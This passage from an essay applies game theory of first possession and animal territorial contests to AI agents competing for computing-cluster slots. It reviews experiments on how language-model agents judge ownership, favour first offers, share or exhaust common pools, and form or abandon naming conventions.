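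The direction of the effect therefore depends on why latecomers fight. When fights are dangerous, accidental challenges from software that ignores its own losses would make incumbents back down more readily, while agents that weigh their losses would challenge less often. The contract game cannot separate these cases, because an agent whose proposal is unacceptable loses only the deal it could have had.

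The equal contract E has no direct counterpart in a single hawk-dove contest, because both agents yielding is not an equilibrium. Agents can establish an equal convention only by looking beyond the single contest, for example by taking turns or sharing the proceeds.

In the contract game, incumbents remain incumbents for life, but an agent on a cluster may hold a slot one day and want someone else's the next. If all agents spend equal time in both roles, no group of them would gain from overturning first possession. The results about group size apply only when the same agents keep arriving late.

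Finally, the waiting times assume that agents deviate independently. Young found that a speech or news story that changes many people's minds at once does not alter which convention is stable, as long as each such event affects only a small part of the population. AI agents could easily violate that condition. If one developer's model runs 70% of the latecomers, a single update could make all of them insist on E. That is more than the 64% needed to leave U in the original example, so the incumbents would have a reason to switch without many independent deviations happening at the same time.

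## When latecomers stop respecting possession

The latecomers discussed so far challenged incumbents by accident or in protest, even though deferring was their best response. But fighting can also become a latecomer's best response. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) argued that respect for possession can itself cause this, because it may leave some contestants with such poor prospects that they have nothing to lose by fighting.

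### How respect changes the payoffs

First possession is stable only if the value of winning (V) is less than the harm from losing (C). Maynard Smith and Parker treated V and C as fixed numbers, but Grafen pointed out that both depend on how the rest of the population behaves.

Suppose a booking on the cluster renews every day and is worth 4 a day, and the loser of a fight still loses 10. If latecomers constantly challenge incumbents, so that a new holder keeps the booking for only two days, winning it is worth 8, less than the 10 lost in a defeat. If everyone respects possession and holders keep their bookings for 30 days, winning one is worth 120. A latecomer that fights an incumbent now has an expected payoff of (120 − 10)/2 = 55, compared with 0 if it yields.

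Respect for possession also means that a contestant has less to lose if it is beaten in a fight. Grafen measures this loss as the difference between what the contestant can expect in future if it retreats and if it fights and loses. In a population where nobody challenges owners, an animal that needs a territory to breed will breed only if it finds a vacant one. If vacancies are extremely rare, retreating leaves it hardly better off than dying in a fight.

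This argument requires holdings to last for some time, contestants to need one to succeed, and vacancies to be rare. The speckled wood butterfly's short-lived sunspots meet none of these conditions, so Grafen accepted that a convention could settle contests over them. He thought a convention might also settle contests between male lions over a receptive female, because each contest decides only a small part of a male's lifetime success. But he expected animals to fight seriously over long-term territories, even at the risk of death.

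### Waiting for a vacancy

Suppose a slot is worth 100 to an agent when the agent gets it. A latecomer can wait, with a chance p of getting a vacant slot in each later period. Or it can fight an incumbent once, with an even chance of winning, but the cluster bans it permanently if it loses. Each period of delay multiplies the slot's present value to the latecomer by d, so d = 0.95 means that each period reduces that value by 5%.

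Fighting is worth 50 on average. If waiting is worth L, then

L = d[100p + (1 − p)L],

because in the next period the latecomer either gets a slot or is back where it started. Solving for L gives 100dp/(1 − d + dp). This is less than 50, so that fighting pays, when

p < (1 − d)/d,

which is about 5% for d = 0.95. In terms of the hawk-dove game, C is the value of waiting, which a banned agent gives up, and V is what a slot adds to that value:

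| Chance of a vacancy per period | Value of waiting (C) | Extra value of a slot (V) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 84 | Fight |
| 5% | 49 | 51 | Fight, by a small margin |
| 10% | 66 | 34 | Wait |

The threshold depends on the latecomer's impatience but not on the slot's value, since waiting and fighting are two ways of getting the same slot. If the latecomer has a deadline and each period of delay reduces the slot's value to it by 20%, it should fight unless the chance of a vacancy is at least 25%. A milder punishment also raises the threshold. With d back at 0.95 and a ban of ten periods instead of a permanent one, fighting is the better choice whenever the chance of a vacancy is below about 13%.

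Incumbents may also be stronger, but Grafen argued that this would not deter contestants who have no other prospects. In the illustration, a latecomer with a one-in-ten chance of winning should still fight if vacancies come up less than about 0.6% of the time.

### Who always loses

Grafen called an asymmetry divisive if respecting it means some individuals will, from some point in their lives, always be on the losing side. Possession of a long-term territory is divisive when vacancies are rare. So is adult size, because the smallest adult loses to everyone and will not grow. He used the term "desperado effect" for the resulting readiness to fight.

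Young animals have a reason to respect a rule that favours the older contestant. They lose now but will win when they are old, unless a fight leaves them seriously injured. A rule that favours the younger contestant is divisive because old animals will lose for the rest of their lives.

A cluster could give priority to the agents that have been running longest, but this would work like the age rule only if latecomers survived long enough to benefit. If users replaced their agents every month and it took a year to reach the front of the queue, a latecomer would gain nothing by waiting. Always favouring the newest model would be divisive in the same way as favouring the young, because a model would never regain priority once a newer one appeared.

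Some animals fight to the death when losing leaves them no future. Leimar and McNamara cite newly emerged honeybee queens, of which at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and in a comparison across species, injuries were more severe where fewer females emerged in each fig. These cases support Grafen's claim about the consequences of losing. They are weaker evidence about ownership, because rival queens are fighting over a colony that neither holds yet.

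Grafen suggested that many of owners' apparent victories are not real contests, which could explain why owners usually win even if desperate intruders fight. An animal looking for a vacant territory has to provoke owners into showing themselves, and it leaves when one appears. An animal that has decided to fight may first test several owners to find the weakest. An observer would record many retreats and one serious fight, although all were part of the same plan to take a territory.

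Someone could misread the records of a computing cluster in the same way. If latecomers withdrew almost every request after an incumbent objected, they might have accepted first possession or might be looking for an incumbent they could beat.

### How fights shorten the queue

Grafen's argument explains why latecomers might fight, but not why they would ever be less aggressive than incumbents. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) pointed out in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that an owner about to lose its only territory is just as desperate as the intruder. They built a model in which the number of rivals and the chance of finding a vacancy depend on how often the animals fight.

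In the model, only territory owners breed. Animals without a territory, called floaters, can take one over when its owner dies or challenge a living owner for it. Some losers die of their injuries, so fighting reduces the number of floaters competing for each vacancy.

Challenging owners can greatly reduce the number of floaters. In one example from Kokko and her co-authors, a floater meets five owners in the time an owner takes to produce one offspring, and 40% of fights kill the loser. Their equations give nine floaters per territory if floaters never challenge owners, but fewer than one for every two territories if they always do. The more the other floaters fight, the more a floater gains by waiting. Owners, by contrast, have more reason to fight when there are fewer challengers, because their territory is more valuable.

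The same thing can happen on the cluster. Suppose one slot falls vacant in each period and goes to a waiting latecomer at random. When d = 0.95, the threshold is exactly 1/19, so a latecomer does better by fighting if more than 19 are waiting. Every fight takes one latecomer out of the queue, because the loser is banned and a latecomer that wins becomes an incumbent. Once only 19 are left, they do just as well by waiting. New arrivals would set off more fights, but most of the queue could go on respecting possession.

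Kokko and colleagues often found this kind of partial respect, in which owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge them. They tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and encounter rates, each time starting from a population in which everyone fought. The population evolved full or partial respect for owners in 592 cases, kept fighting in 398, and reached the mirror convention in only 10. In those 10, owners died from causes other than fighting at, on average, 44 times the rate floaters did, which is unlikely in nature.

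In the model, all floaters (animals without a territory) respect possession only if fights are dangerous and owners often die of other causes, so that vacancies keep appearing. None do when owners live long, floaters die young and rarely find new territories, and fights do little harm. The model therefore confirms that desperados, floaters who fight because they have little to lose, can exist, but it also shows that their fights can improve the prospects of those who wait.

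Differences in strength made floaters more cautious without changing the overall pattern. In one example, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong. When half were born strong and always beat the weak, the figure fell to about 23%, because 94% of owners were strong. In *Multiple Asymmetry and Concord Resolutions of a Conflict*, priority shifts from owners to larger animals as free habitats become scarcer, potential intruders live shorter lives, owners live longer and losing a fight does less harm.

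### Reputation and punishment

An incumbent can also discourage challenges by becoming known for fighting back. If a latecomer is certain to fight, an incumbent that cares only about the current contest does better to yield, so its threat to resist is not credible. But if other potential challengers are watching, fighting once may prevent many later fights.

In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, Berger and De Silva (2021) studied challengers that could check an owner's reputation before deciding whether to take its property. Checking lowered a challenger's payoff but revealed how the owner had reacted the last time someone took its property. Deterrence usually developed if checking lowered payoffs much less than fighting did, except in populations that started with too many challengers that took and owners that yielded. In one simulation with 10,000 agents, about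 70% of challengers came to respect ownership without checking, and about 20% checked first.

Deterrence broke down when challengers could see much more of an owner's history. The prize was worth 1 and each side lost 1.5 in a fight, so an owner needed to fight back only 40% of the time to make taking unprofitable. Owners with long visible records had a reason to fight about that often and no more. Once they all did so, challengers learned nothing by checking an owner's record, and checking reduced their payoff, so they stopped. Owners then had no reason to keep up their reputations, more of them yielded, and challengers began taking again. In one run, 35 visible past reactions were enough to cause this.

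Defence can work as punishment even if it never saves the resource. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, simulated owners that could attack thieves but could not reduce the amount they stole. Owners still evolved to attack, and theft became rare, because intruders remembered which owners had attacked them and avoided those owners. This required intruders to learn about individual owners and adjust their behaviour, and owners to differ in how readily they attacked. When defence was especially harmful to owners, it could still evolve if 10% of the population were made tough, so that they suffered only a fifth of the usual harm from fighting.

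Copies of the same AI model might all defend their slots equally often, leaving latecomers little to learn about individual incumbents. Hinsch and Komdeur also limited their argument to resources that an owner and a thief can share, such as the food in a territory, so their argument fits shared storage or bandwidth better than an hour in which only one job can run.

Neither model includes Grafen's desperados. Berger and De Silva assigned the roles of owner and challenger at random in each round, so a challenger in one round could be an owner in the next. Hinsch and Komdeur's intruders could look for food on common land instead of stealing. The two models show how owners can deter opportunists, who have something to fall back on.

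Reputation does less to stop contestants that have no alternative. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2023) models agents that suffer badly whenever their resources fall below a critical level. Agents below that level generally did best to steal, however many potential victims were ready to fight. Since thieves preferred easy targets, a reputation for toughness diverted them to other victims without reducing the number of thefts. De Courson and colleagues compare such a reputation to a bicycle lock, which protects one bicycle but shifts the theft to the unlocked one beside it. On a cluster, an incumbent known for fighting back might keep its slot while just as many latecomers still tried to take one.

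In the model, other agents became violent to protect themselves, and the violence could continue after poverty had fallen. When nearly everyone was ready to fight, thieves mostly targeted the few who weren't. If the same happened among software agents, incumbents might keep fighting every challenger long after new slots had made most latecomers willing to wait.

### What an AI agent has to lose

A software agent usually works for someone else, so the relevant loss is the user's. Suppose the cluster bans an agent that has lost a fight, and the user can start an identical copy under a new account a minute later. The user then risks only the price of the account. This makes challenges attractive even when vacancies are common, because a user whose agent loses a fight keeps their place among those waiting.

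Banning the user instead would put all of its agents at risk. How well this works depends on the user's other options. Suppose a slot is worth 100 and the user could get 70 from a different cluster. Winning the slot would add only 30, so at even odds any penalty above 30 for losing would deter the user. A user with nowhere else to go would fight unless the penalty was above 100. If the other cluster enforced the same ban, the first user would also lose the 70 if it fought and lost, and that would deter it without any further penalty.

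For users without good alternatives, the penalties would have to be much larger. In the illustration with a 1% chance of a vacancy, a permanent ban takes away only the value of waiting, which is 16. To make fighting unprofitable, the operator would also have to charge losers more than 68, which they might not be able to pay.

De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, show why penalties can fail. Their agents chose between working alone, cooperating and stealing, and were seriously harmed if their resources fell below a critical level. The most desperate agents did best to steal even if they had a 90% chance of being punished, because only a successful theft could get them back above that level at once. Doubling the punishment made little difference. Agents were less inclined to steal when those with few resources were very likely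 to recover by other means. Frequent vacancies on a cluster would similarly give latecomers a chance to get resources without taking them from others.

People do seem to steal more when desperate, but they respond to punishment more than this model predicts. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments that tested this with 1,000 adults in Britain and the United States. Players lost money for each round in which their points were below a threshold. In the first experiment, a player who tried to steal had an even chance of gaining 20 points or losing 40, yet the odds that a player would steal were 2.6 times as high below the threshold as above it. A later experiment varied the punishment for getting caught, and the severity seemed to have some influence on players. Software agents might behave differently. An agent trained only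 to meet a target might take any chance of reaching it, however far short it would fall if it failed.

Preventing takeovers may be more reliable than punishing them. In the same illustration, waiting is worth 16 and a slot is worth 100, so a latecomer does better to wait if its chance of winning is below 16%. The operator could reverse three-quarters of successful takeovers, which would reduce a 50% chance to 12.5%. If it controls the ledger, it can refuse to let anyone cancel another user's booking. Latecomers would then have no reason to fight, even if they expected little from waiting.

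Enforcement by others may explain why some animals submit even when submitting is likely to kill them. When a colony of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* loses its queen, the workers raise several replacements, of which normally only one survives. Cronin and Monnin (2009), in *Bourgeois queens and high stakes games in the ant Aphaenogaster senilis*, observed pairs of new queens and found that the first-born won 76% of the 50 contests that produced a winner. One queen usually dominated the other, and the subordinate queen never fought back, even during attacks lasting more than half an hour.

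In about half the groups, Cronin and Monnin had removed one of the first-born queen's mandibles, which she needed to bite, but these queens won as often as intact first-born queens. They concluded that workers probably choose the winner by its fertility, which gives the first-born a head start, and then kill the other queen. If so, a subordinate queen might be killed even if she beat her rival in a fight. The rivals are also full sisters, so the loser passes on many of her genes through the winner's offspring, and a fight that injured both could destroy the colony. We cannot tell from the observations how much each reason contributes.

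Both reasons could apply to software. An operator that decides who keeps a slot has the same role as the workers, and two agents working for the same company are like the sisters. The company benefits whichever job runs and loses if a fight crashes both, so a latecomer has a reason to yield even if it will never hold a slot itself.

Agents working for rival users have no such common interest. Latecomers shut out of the slots have a reason to fight if their users depend on the cluster, vacancies are rare, and a failed takeover puts little else at risk. They would then challenge possessors repeatedly instead of respecting first possession, at least until the queue was short enough to make waiting the better option. If the operator blocks every takeover, the exclusion can last as long as the blocking continues. But the latecomers are then yielding only because they cannot win, and if the protection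 failed, those with the worst prospects would have the most reason to attack.

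## What experiments with language-model agents show

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about property, queues and quarrels, so agents built on them may tend to give way to a holder, or ignore one, before their first contest. This could be tested directly by having such agents play a hawk-dove game in which one of them visibly holds the prize, but no published experiment appears to have done so. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how models judge ownership, choose among sellers and settle on shared names.

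These results are easy to over-read, because accepting a first offer and agreeing on a name both differ from respecting possession:

| What happens | What the agents want | Why coming first might matter |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer accepts the first offer | The buyer wants a good deal and each seller wants the sale | The buyer stops looking, so slower sellers never get to compete |
| Two agents agree on a name | Both want to say the same thing | An early name may spread, but everyone earns the same whichever name wins |
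| A latecomer respects possession | Both want something only one can have | The latecomer gives way and gets nothing |

Only in the last case does an agent give up something it could have fought for.

### How models judge competing claims

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 short stories to 108 people in China and to 24 configurations of language models from several developers. In each story, two to four parties had some claim to the same thing. Respondents divided 100 points among the parties according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. They were asked to judge intuitively and not to rely on legal precedents. Each model configuration answered every story five times.

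One story is close to a textbook dispute over first possession. Someone uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up. Another person later finds the amber and takes it. The typical human answer was to give all 100 points to the person who took it. One group of models typically gave that person 70 points, and the other gave only 40, leaving the larger share to the person who uncovered the amber.

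Hume's two Greek colonies quarrelled over what counts as taking possession first. Two agents could do the same if their models came from different groups and each acted for one of the claimants. Each could then believe that its own user had the better claim, and both would fight. On a cluster, for example, one agent might start booking a free slot and lose its connection, and another might then book the same slot. A ledger of completed bookings prevents a fight only if both agents accept that a completed booking, not an attempted one, establishes the claim.

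Such disagreements were less common among models than among people. Xiao and colleagues found that two models allocated 83% of points in the same way on average, compared with 70% for two people and 70% for a person and a model. The models reached a shared judgment in 28 of the 42 stories, and people did so in 18. Models split into distinct camps in 5 stories, and people did so in 14.

This agreement should help any convention about possession, since such a convention works only if both sides read the situation alike. But the models also divided the points more evenly than people did. On a scale from 0 (one claimant gets everything) to 1 (all get the same), the models' answers averaged 0.79 and people's averaged 0.51. This doesn't settle who should run a job in an hour that can't be split. An agent that gives the latecomer a 40% claim might still let the incumbent keep the slot every time,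 or it might support a challenge or suggest taking turns.

The models also gave more weight to work than people did. When a smith made a sword from someone else's iron, one group of people gave the smith about 14 points and a larger group gave about 70. The models agreed on 70. The maker's average share was 43 points lower for a necklace made from someone else's gold than for a rabbit woven from someone else's grass when people judged, but only 21 points lower when models did. Models might therefore judge that an incumbent that has spent hours processing data in its slot has a stronger claim than one that has just arrived.

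Xiao and colleagues compared stories that differed in whether other people treated a later holder as the owner. With this recognition, the models gave the later holder 16 points more, while human respondents gave about 4 points less. The stories also differed in other details, so recognition may not account for the whole gap. If it does, models are readier than people to accept Hume's idea that long, undisputed possession creates a title. This would protect whichever agent holds a slot now, even against one that held it earlier and lost it.

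All of these judgments came from onlookers with no stake in the outcome. A model may judge differently when its own user wants the amber.

### When buyers take the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market where language-model assistants shopped on behalf of customers and language-model service agents sold for invented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

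If the first of two otherwise equal offers is ten times as likely to win as the second, it gets 91% of the sales. At thirty times, it gets 97%. A business in such a market would gain more from buying faster servers than from improving its food, much as traders on Arbitrum bought faster connections. The same few businesses could win nearly every sale for as long as they stayed the fastest.

This would be a lasting advantage from speed, but it would not come from a first-possession convention, because the slower businesses do not defer to the faster one. They compete again for each new customer and lose because the buyer has stopped comparing offers. The buyer could therefore remove the advantage by using an assistant that collected offers for a minute before reading any of them, which would not reward answering in the first second.

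An agent might favour whichever offer comes first in its list. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve open-weight models play several classic games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When he swapped the order in which the prompt listed that game's two actions and changed nothing else, the cooperation rate of one model, Qwen3-14B, fell by 58 percentage points.

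The marketplace results date from October 2025, and the models tested are now well behind the best ones. Current agents may compare offers more carefully, so the direction of the bias is more likely to hold for them than its size.

### Taking turns

Two agents that want the same daily slot could share it by alternating, but there is little evidence that language models do this unprompted, and some of it is old. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) recount an experiment by Akata and colleagues that used a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Taking turns would have been fair and easy, but GPT-4, a model from 2023, could not match even a simple pattern of alternation.

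Mori and Johnson ran a related experiment with newer models. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They could not communicate, but they saw how many agents had made requests in the previous five to ten rounds. An agent gained a point if it made a request and total requests stayed within capacity, or if it made no request and total requests exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

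Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, although the runs also differed in other ways. Random choice would have done better than either, since three agents that each requested a single unit with a probability of one third would overload the system only 25.9% of the time.

The scoring explains part of this failure. With three agents and one unit, if one agent makes a request, it gains a point and the other two lose one. If two agents make requests, the system overloads, and those two lose a point while the agent that held back gains one. The group's total score is the same in both cases, so the agents as a group had no reason to prefer a working system to an overloaded one. If each agent cared only about its own score and all made requests with the same probability, each would make a request half the time and the system would overload in half of all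 rounds. With four agents and two units, it would overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded the system about this often, and the larger ones did so more often.

Many agents settled into lasting habits. Mori and Johnson classed 27% of them as aggressive, 25% as conservative and 48% as opportunistic. If aggressive agents regularly got the unit while conservative ones held back, the result would resemble a division between incumbents and latecomers. But some agents were told to be cautious, contrarian or optimistic, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the groups may partly reflect the wording of those prompts. Also, no agent kept a unit from one round to the next, so there was no existing possession for other agents to respect.

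### Fairness among bidders

Agents that bid for shares of a resource have behaved more cooperatively. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a divisible resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share equal to that bid divided by the sum of all bids.

Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the resource, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. When agents were told to maximise their payoff in the current round only, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. When they were instead told that the game had ten rounds and that lower bids would benefit everyone, they cut their bids until they were close to the best joint outcome.

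Fairness was prominent in the agents' written reasoning. They tried to keep their bids close to one another's and assumed the others valued the resource as they did. They abandoned equality when it became too expensive, and they cared less about the others' payoffs as the last round approached. When they could see only the total of all bids, they did not reach the best joint outcome.

This is weak evidence that agents would share with latecomers. In the prompt, the researchers suggested low bids as a signal and told agents to punish anyone who exploited them, so the cooperation was partly a result of these instructions. The agents also all started out equal, with no incumbent.

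The experiment does show that bidders can cooperate without changing how a resource is divided. If they all cut their bids by the same factor, their shares stay the same and only the seller loses. Similarly, Wintermute and Selini paid Arbitrum much less once they had stopped bidding seriously against each other. With proportional shares, however, low bids also make it cheaper for newcomers to enter. A newcomer could get a third of the resource by bidding 0.1 against two bids of 0.1, but would need to bid 0.5 against two bids of 0.5. Where the highest bidder takes everything, a newcomer that outbids an incumbent may provoke the incumbent into bidding seriously again.

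### What agents do with a privileged position

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested how models behave when one agent has more power than the others. Four agents running on the same model drew on a pool of 120 units for up to twelve rounds. After each round, the remaining units doubled, up to a maximum of 120, but the pool collapsed if fewer than 12 remained. Each agent earned one point for every three units it took and a quarter of a point for every unit left in the pool.

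In the equal version, all four agents chose at the same time and could take at most 30 units each. In another version, one agent, the "boss", had the same limit but chose last and could see what the others had taken. A "king" also chose last but could take everything that was left.

Of the six models for which Borah gives detailed results, five sustained the pool for all twelve rounds in every run when the agents were equal. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so with a boss, and only GPT-4o did with a king. When GPT-4o-mini was king, it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool lasted one round.

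Such greed earns the king less than restraint would. Suppose the three other agents take 15 units each and leave 75. A king that takes all 75 earns 25 points, and the game ends. If it takes 15 instead, it earns 5 points for those and 15 for its quarter of the remaining 60. The pool then grows back to 120, so the king can earn 20 points in every round, or 240 in all. In one run that lasted to the end, GPT-4o's king took little until the final round and then took a large share, which served it even better.

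The boss and the king both went last, so neither was an early mover. The experiment therefore tests how models use an advantage once they have it. For lock-in, it suggests that an incumbent holding a resource that can run out might exhaust it and lose its lead, even without a challenger. The holder of a slot of computing time would not face this risk, because an hour of computing time does not wear out in this way.

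### How many dissenters overturn a convention

Naming experiments measure how well a convention withstands agents that refuse to follow it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random, all running on the same model. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and its prompt did not mention a wider group.

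With each of the four models tested, the whole group ended up using the same letter. When agents running Meta's Llama-3.1 had two letters to choose from, those that had matched their first partner kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had not matched switched 97.3% of the time. As a result, whichever letter gains a lead tends to spread.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used a different letter from the one the group had settled on. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama-3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama-2. The range is so wide partly because models were biased towards one of the two letters, and a convention on that letter was harder to overturn, so the two extremes may not be directly comparable.

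A rough benchmark for such figures is a very large group in which each ordinary agent uses whatever name most of its last five partners used. If 10% of the group are committed to a new name, an ordinary agent meets three or more of them in five meetings less than 1% of the time, and the old name survives. If 25% are committed, this happens about 10% of the time, and the agents that switch help convert others until the old name disappears. The tipping point under this simple rule is about 17%.

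Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured tipping points for four models in simulated groups of 10,000. They used eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and recorded in advance how likely each model was to choose either word after every possible history. When any agent could meet any other, the median share of committed agents needed was as follows:

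| Model | To overturn the word the model favours | To overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o keeps its favoured word about as firmly as benchmark agents that copy the majority, while the other three models keep theirs more firmly.

Bin Tareaf ran a similar test with 24 agents, ten names and smaller models. In people, the tipping point in a comparable experiment was between 21% and 25%. None of the models for which he could estimate one fell in that range:

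| Smallest share tested that overturned the convention in at least half of runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini |
| More than 40%, the highest share tested | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B |
| No convention formed | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |

He did not run the test on the twelfth model, R1-Distill. Size does not explain the pattern, since within the Qwen3 family the 14-billion-parameter model held out longest and the 32-billion-parameter model gave in soonest.

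The position of the committed agents can matter more than their number. Passaro and colleagues also placed agents on networks where a few agents had many contacts and most had few. On the most unequal network, the median tipping point was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest. A broker that deals with every seller in a market could therefore do far more to change a convention than a customer that deals with two.

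Conventions were usually easier to overturn on sparse networks as well. With Phi-4, it took 28.8% to overturn a favoured word when every agent could meet every other, but 12.8% when each had only four contacts. This fits the earlier example of the ring, where a new convention could take hold among a few neighbours and spread from there. Llama-3.1's favoured words, however, were harder to overturn on the sparse network, at 30.7%.

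None of these percentages applies to first possession. In the naming experiments, an agent loses nothing by switching to its partner's name, since both agents score the same on either name. But an incumbent that yields to a committed challenger loses its slot, and one that resists risks a fight. Committed challengers would also take damage in every fight, whereas committed agents in the naming experiments lose only a few points.

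### When the model decides in advance

In Axtell and colleagues' simulations of classes, chance determined which group came out ahead. Chance matters less in large groups of language-model agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated naming games in groups of very different sizes. In small groups, a word that got ahead early by luck often won. As groups grew, the same word won more and more often, and beyond a certain size it won every time the group reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair.

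An individual agent's first choice did not reliably predict which option a group would settle on. When the options were "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent tended to choose "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The result also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but groups running on QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

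So in a large group of copies of one model, going first does not help an agent establish a particular word, because the model's biases decide the outcome. If this also held for conflicts over resources, the choice between first possession and the mirror convention would depend more on which model the agents ran on than on early events. No experiment has shown which of the two conventions any model is biased towards.

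Bin Tareaf found that agents could agree on a name with hardly any interaction. In five models for which he had kept full records, agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the same names in a different order, all five models still settled on that name, but only after 75 to 129 meetings. The agents shared a preference for the name itself, and seeing the list in the same order had helped them agree on it faster. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs with shuffled lists and took at least 14 times as long.

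*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for whether such a pattern is a genuine norm. The agents' behaviour must become more alike. It must depend, or have once depended, on their ability to reward or punish one another. Finally, similar groups must be able to end up with different patterns. A large group of copies that always settles on the same word fails this last test, however stable the word is.

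The test about rewards and punishments matters more for respect for possession. A language model might yield because it predicts that the incumbent will fight back, or only because the people whose writing it was trained on usually yielded. Both would lead to the same behavior as long as fights were damaging. If a failed takeover did the challenger almost no harm, a latecomer that weighed the payoffs would start to challenge incumbents, while one that followed a trained habit would keep yielding. That habit would let incumbents keep their slots even when nothing in the payoffs protected them.

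### What a model update does to a convention

An operator can replace all the agents in a group within minutes, which doesn't happen in groups of animals or people. None of these experiments replaced one model with another partway through, but their results allow some predictions, which depend largely on what the new agents remember.

Suppose first that the operator replaces agents a few at a time and gives the new ones no records. Flint Ashery and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1 suggest that the newcomers would adapt almost immediately. An agent with no memory picks each of two letters about half the time. After a single meeting with an agent that uses the established letter, it uses that letter at least 97% of the time. A convention can therefore outlast every agent that helped to create it, as long as newcomers always have enough established agents to meet.

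If the operator replaces every agent at once and wipes the records, the group loses its convention. A large group would then settle on whichever option its new model is biased towards. For example, if GPT-4o agents replaced QwQ agents that had agreed on "her", the group would end up with "his".

The experiments come closest to testing the remaining case, an update that replaces every agent but keeps the records. To measure tipping points, Passaro and colleagues filled their agents' memories with invented meetings in which everybody had used the same word. A new model that inherits its predecessor's logs is in much the same position. In most cases the established word held until enough committed agents opposed it. But Llama agents whose memories contained only "her" switched to "his" on every sparse network tested, without any committed agents. So an update from QwQ to Llama could end a convention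 on "her" even if the new agents remembered only that word, while an update from QwQ to GPT-4o would probably leave it in place.

Successive models from one developer can differ as much as models from rival developers. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, the lowest figure, 2%, came from Llama-3 and the highest, 67%, from Llama-2. The group of Llama-3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure. A convention that seemed safe under one version could therefore be fragile under the next.

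A large established majority may help protect a convention. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely agents were to adopt an opinion depending on how the rest of the group was divided. For three models, including GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the models' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. A new model that could see what most agents were doing might therefore conform even if it was biased towards a different convention. In the naming games, by contrast, agents saw only what their last few partners did. An operator who published statistics on how often latecomers yield could unintentionally make the existing convention more durable.

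Shared training thus helps a convention persist while the model stays the same, because the model's copies share the same biases and will tend to rebuild the convention after a disturbance. It also makes the convention more vulnerable to a model update, which changes all the copies at once. If only some agents in a population came from the developer issuing the update, the effect would lie somewhere in between. The naming experiments cannot show how such a mixed population would behave, because each group ran on a single model.

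### What a direct test would need

The Rome experiment by Fabbri and colleagues could be adapted to test how possession affects language-model agents. They would play the same game, with some pairs distinguished by who holds the tokens and others only by a colour. If holders kept the tokens more reliably than "red" agents did, possession would be having an effect beyond that of an arbitrary label. The prompt would have to avoid words such as "owner", as the Rome instructions did, and vary the order in which it listed the actions.

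A model might also recognise the hawk-dove game and reproduce the play described in its training data. Changing the payoffs would help to detect this. A latecomer should stop yielding once the prize is worth more than the penalty for losing a fight, so agents that kept yielding would be following a habit rather than responding to the payoffs.

Bin Tareaf's results suggest that many would. In one of his games, an agent could accept or reject an offered share of 100 points. Normally it got nothing for rejecting, but in a second version it got 40 points, so it should have rejected anything lower. Both versions used the same series of offers. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group with special training in reasoning, chose the right minimum offer to accept. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. All twelve models were small enough to run on a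 single consumer graphics card, and the strongest current models may respond to payoffs much better.

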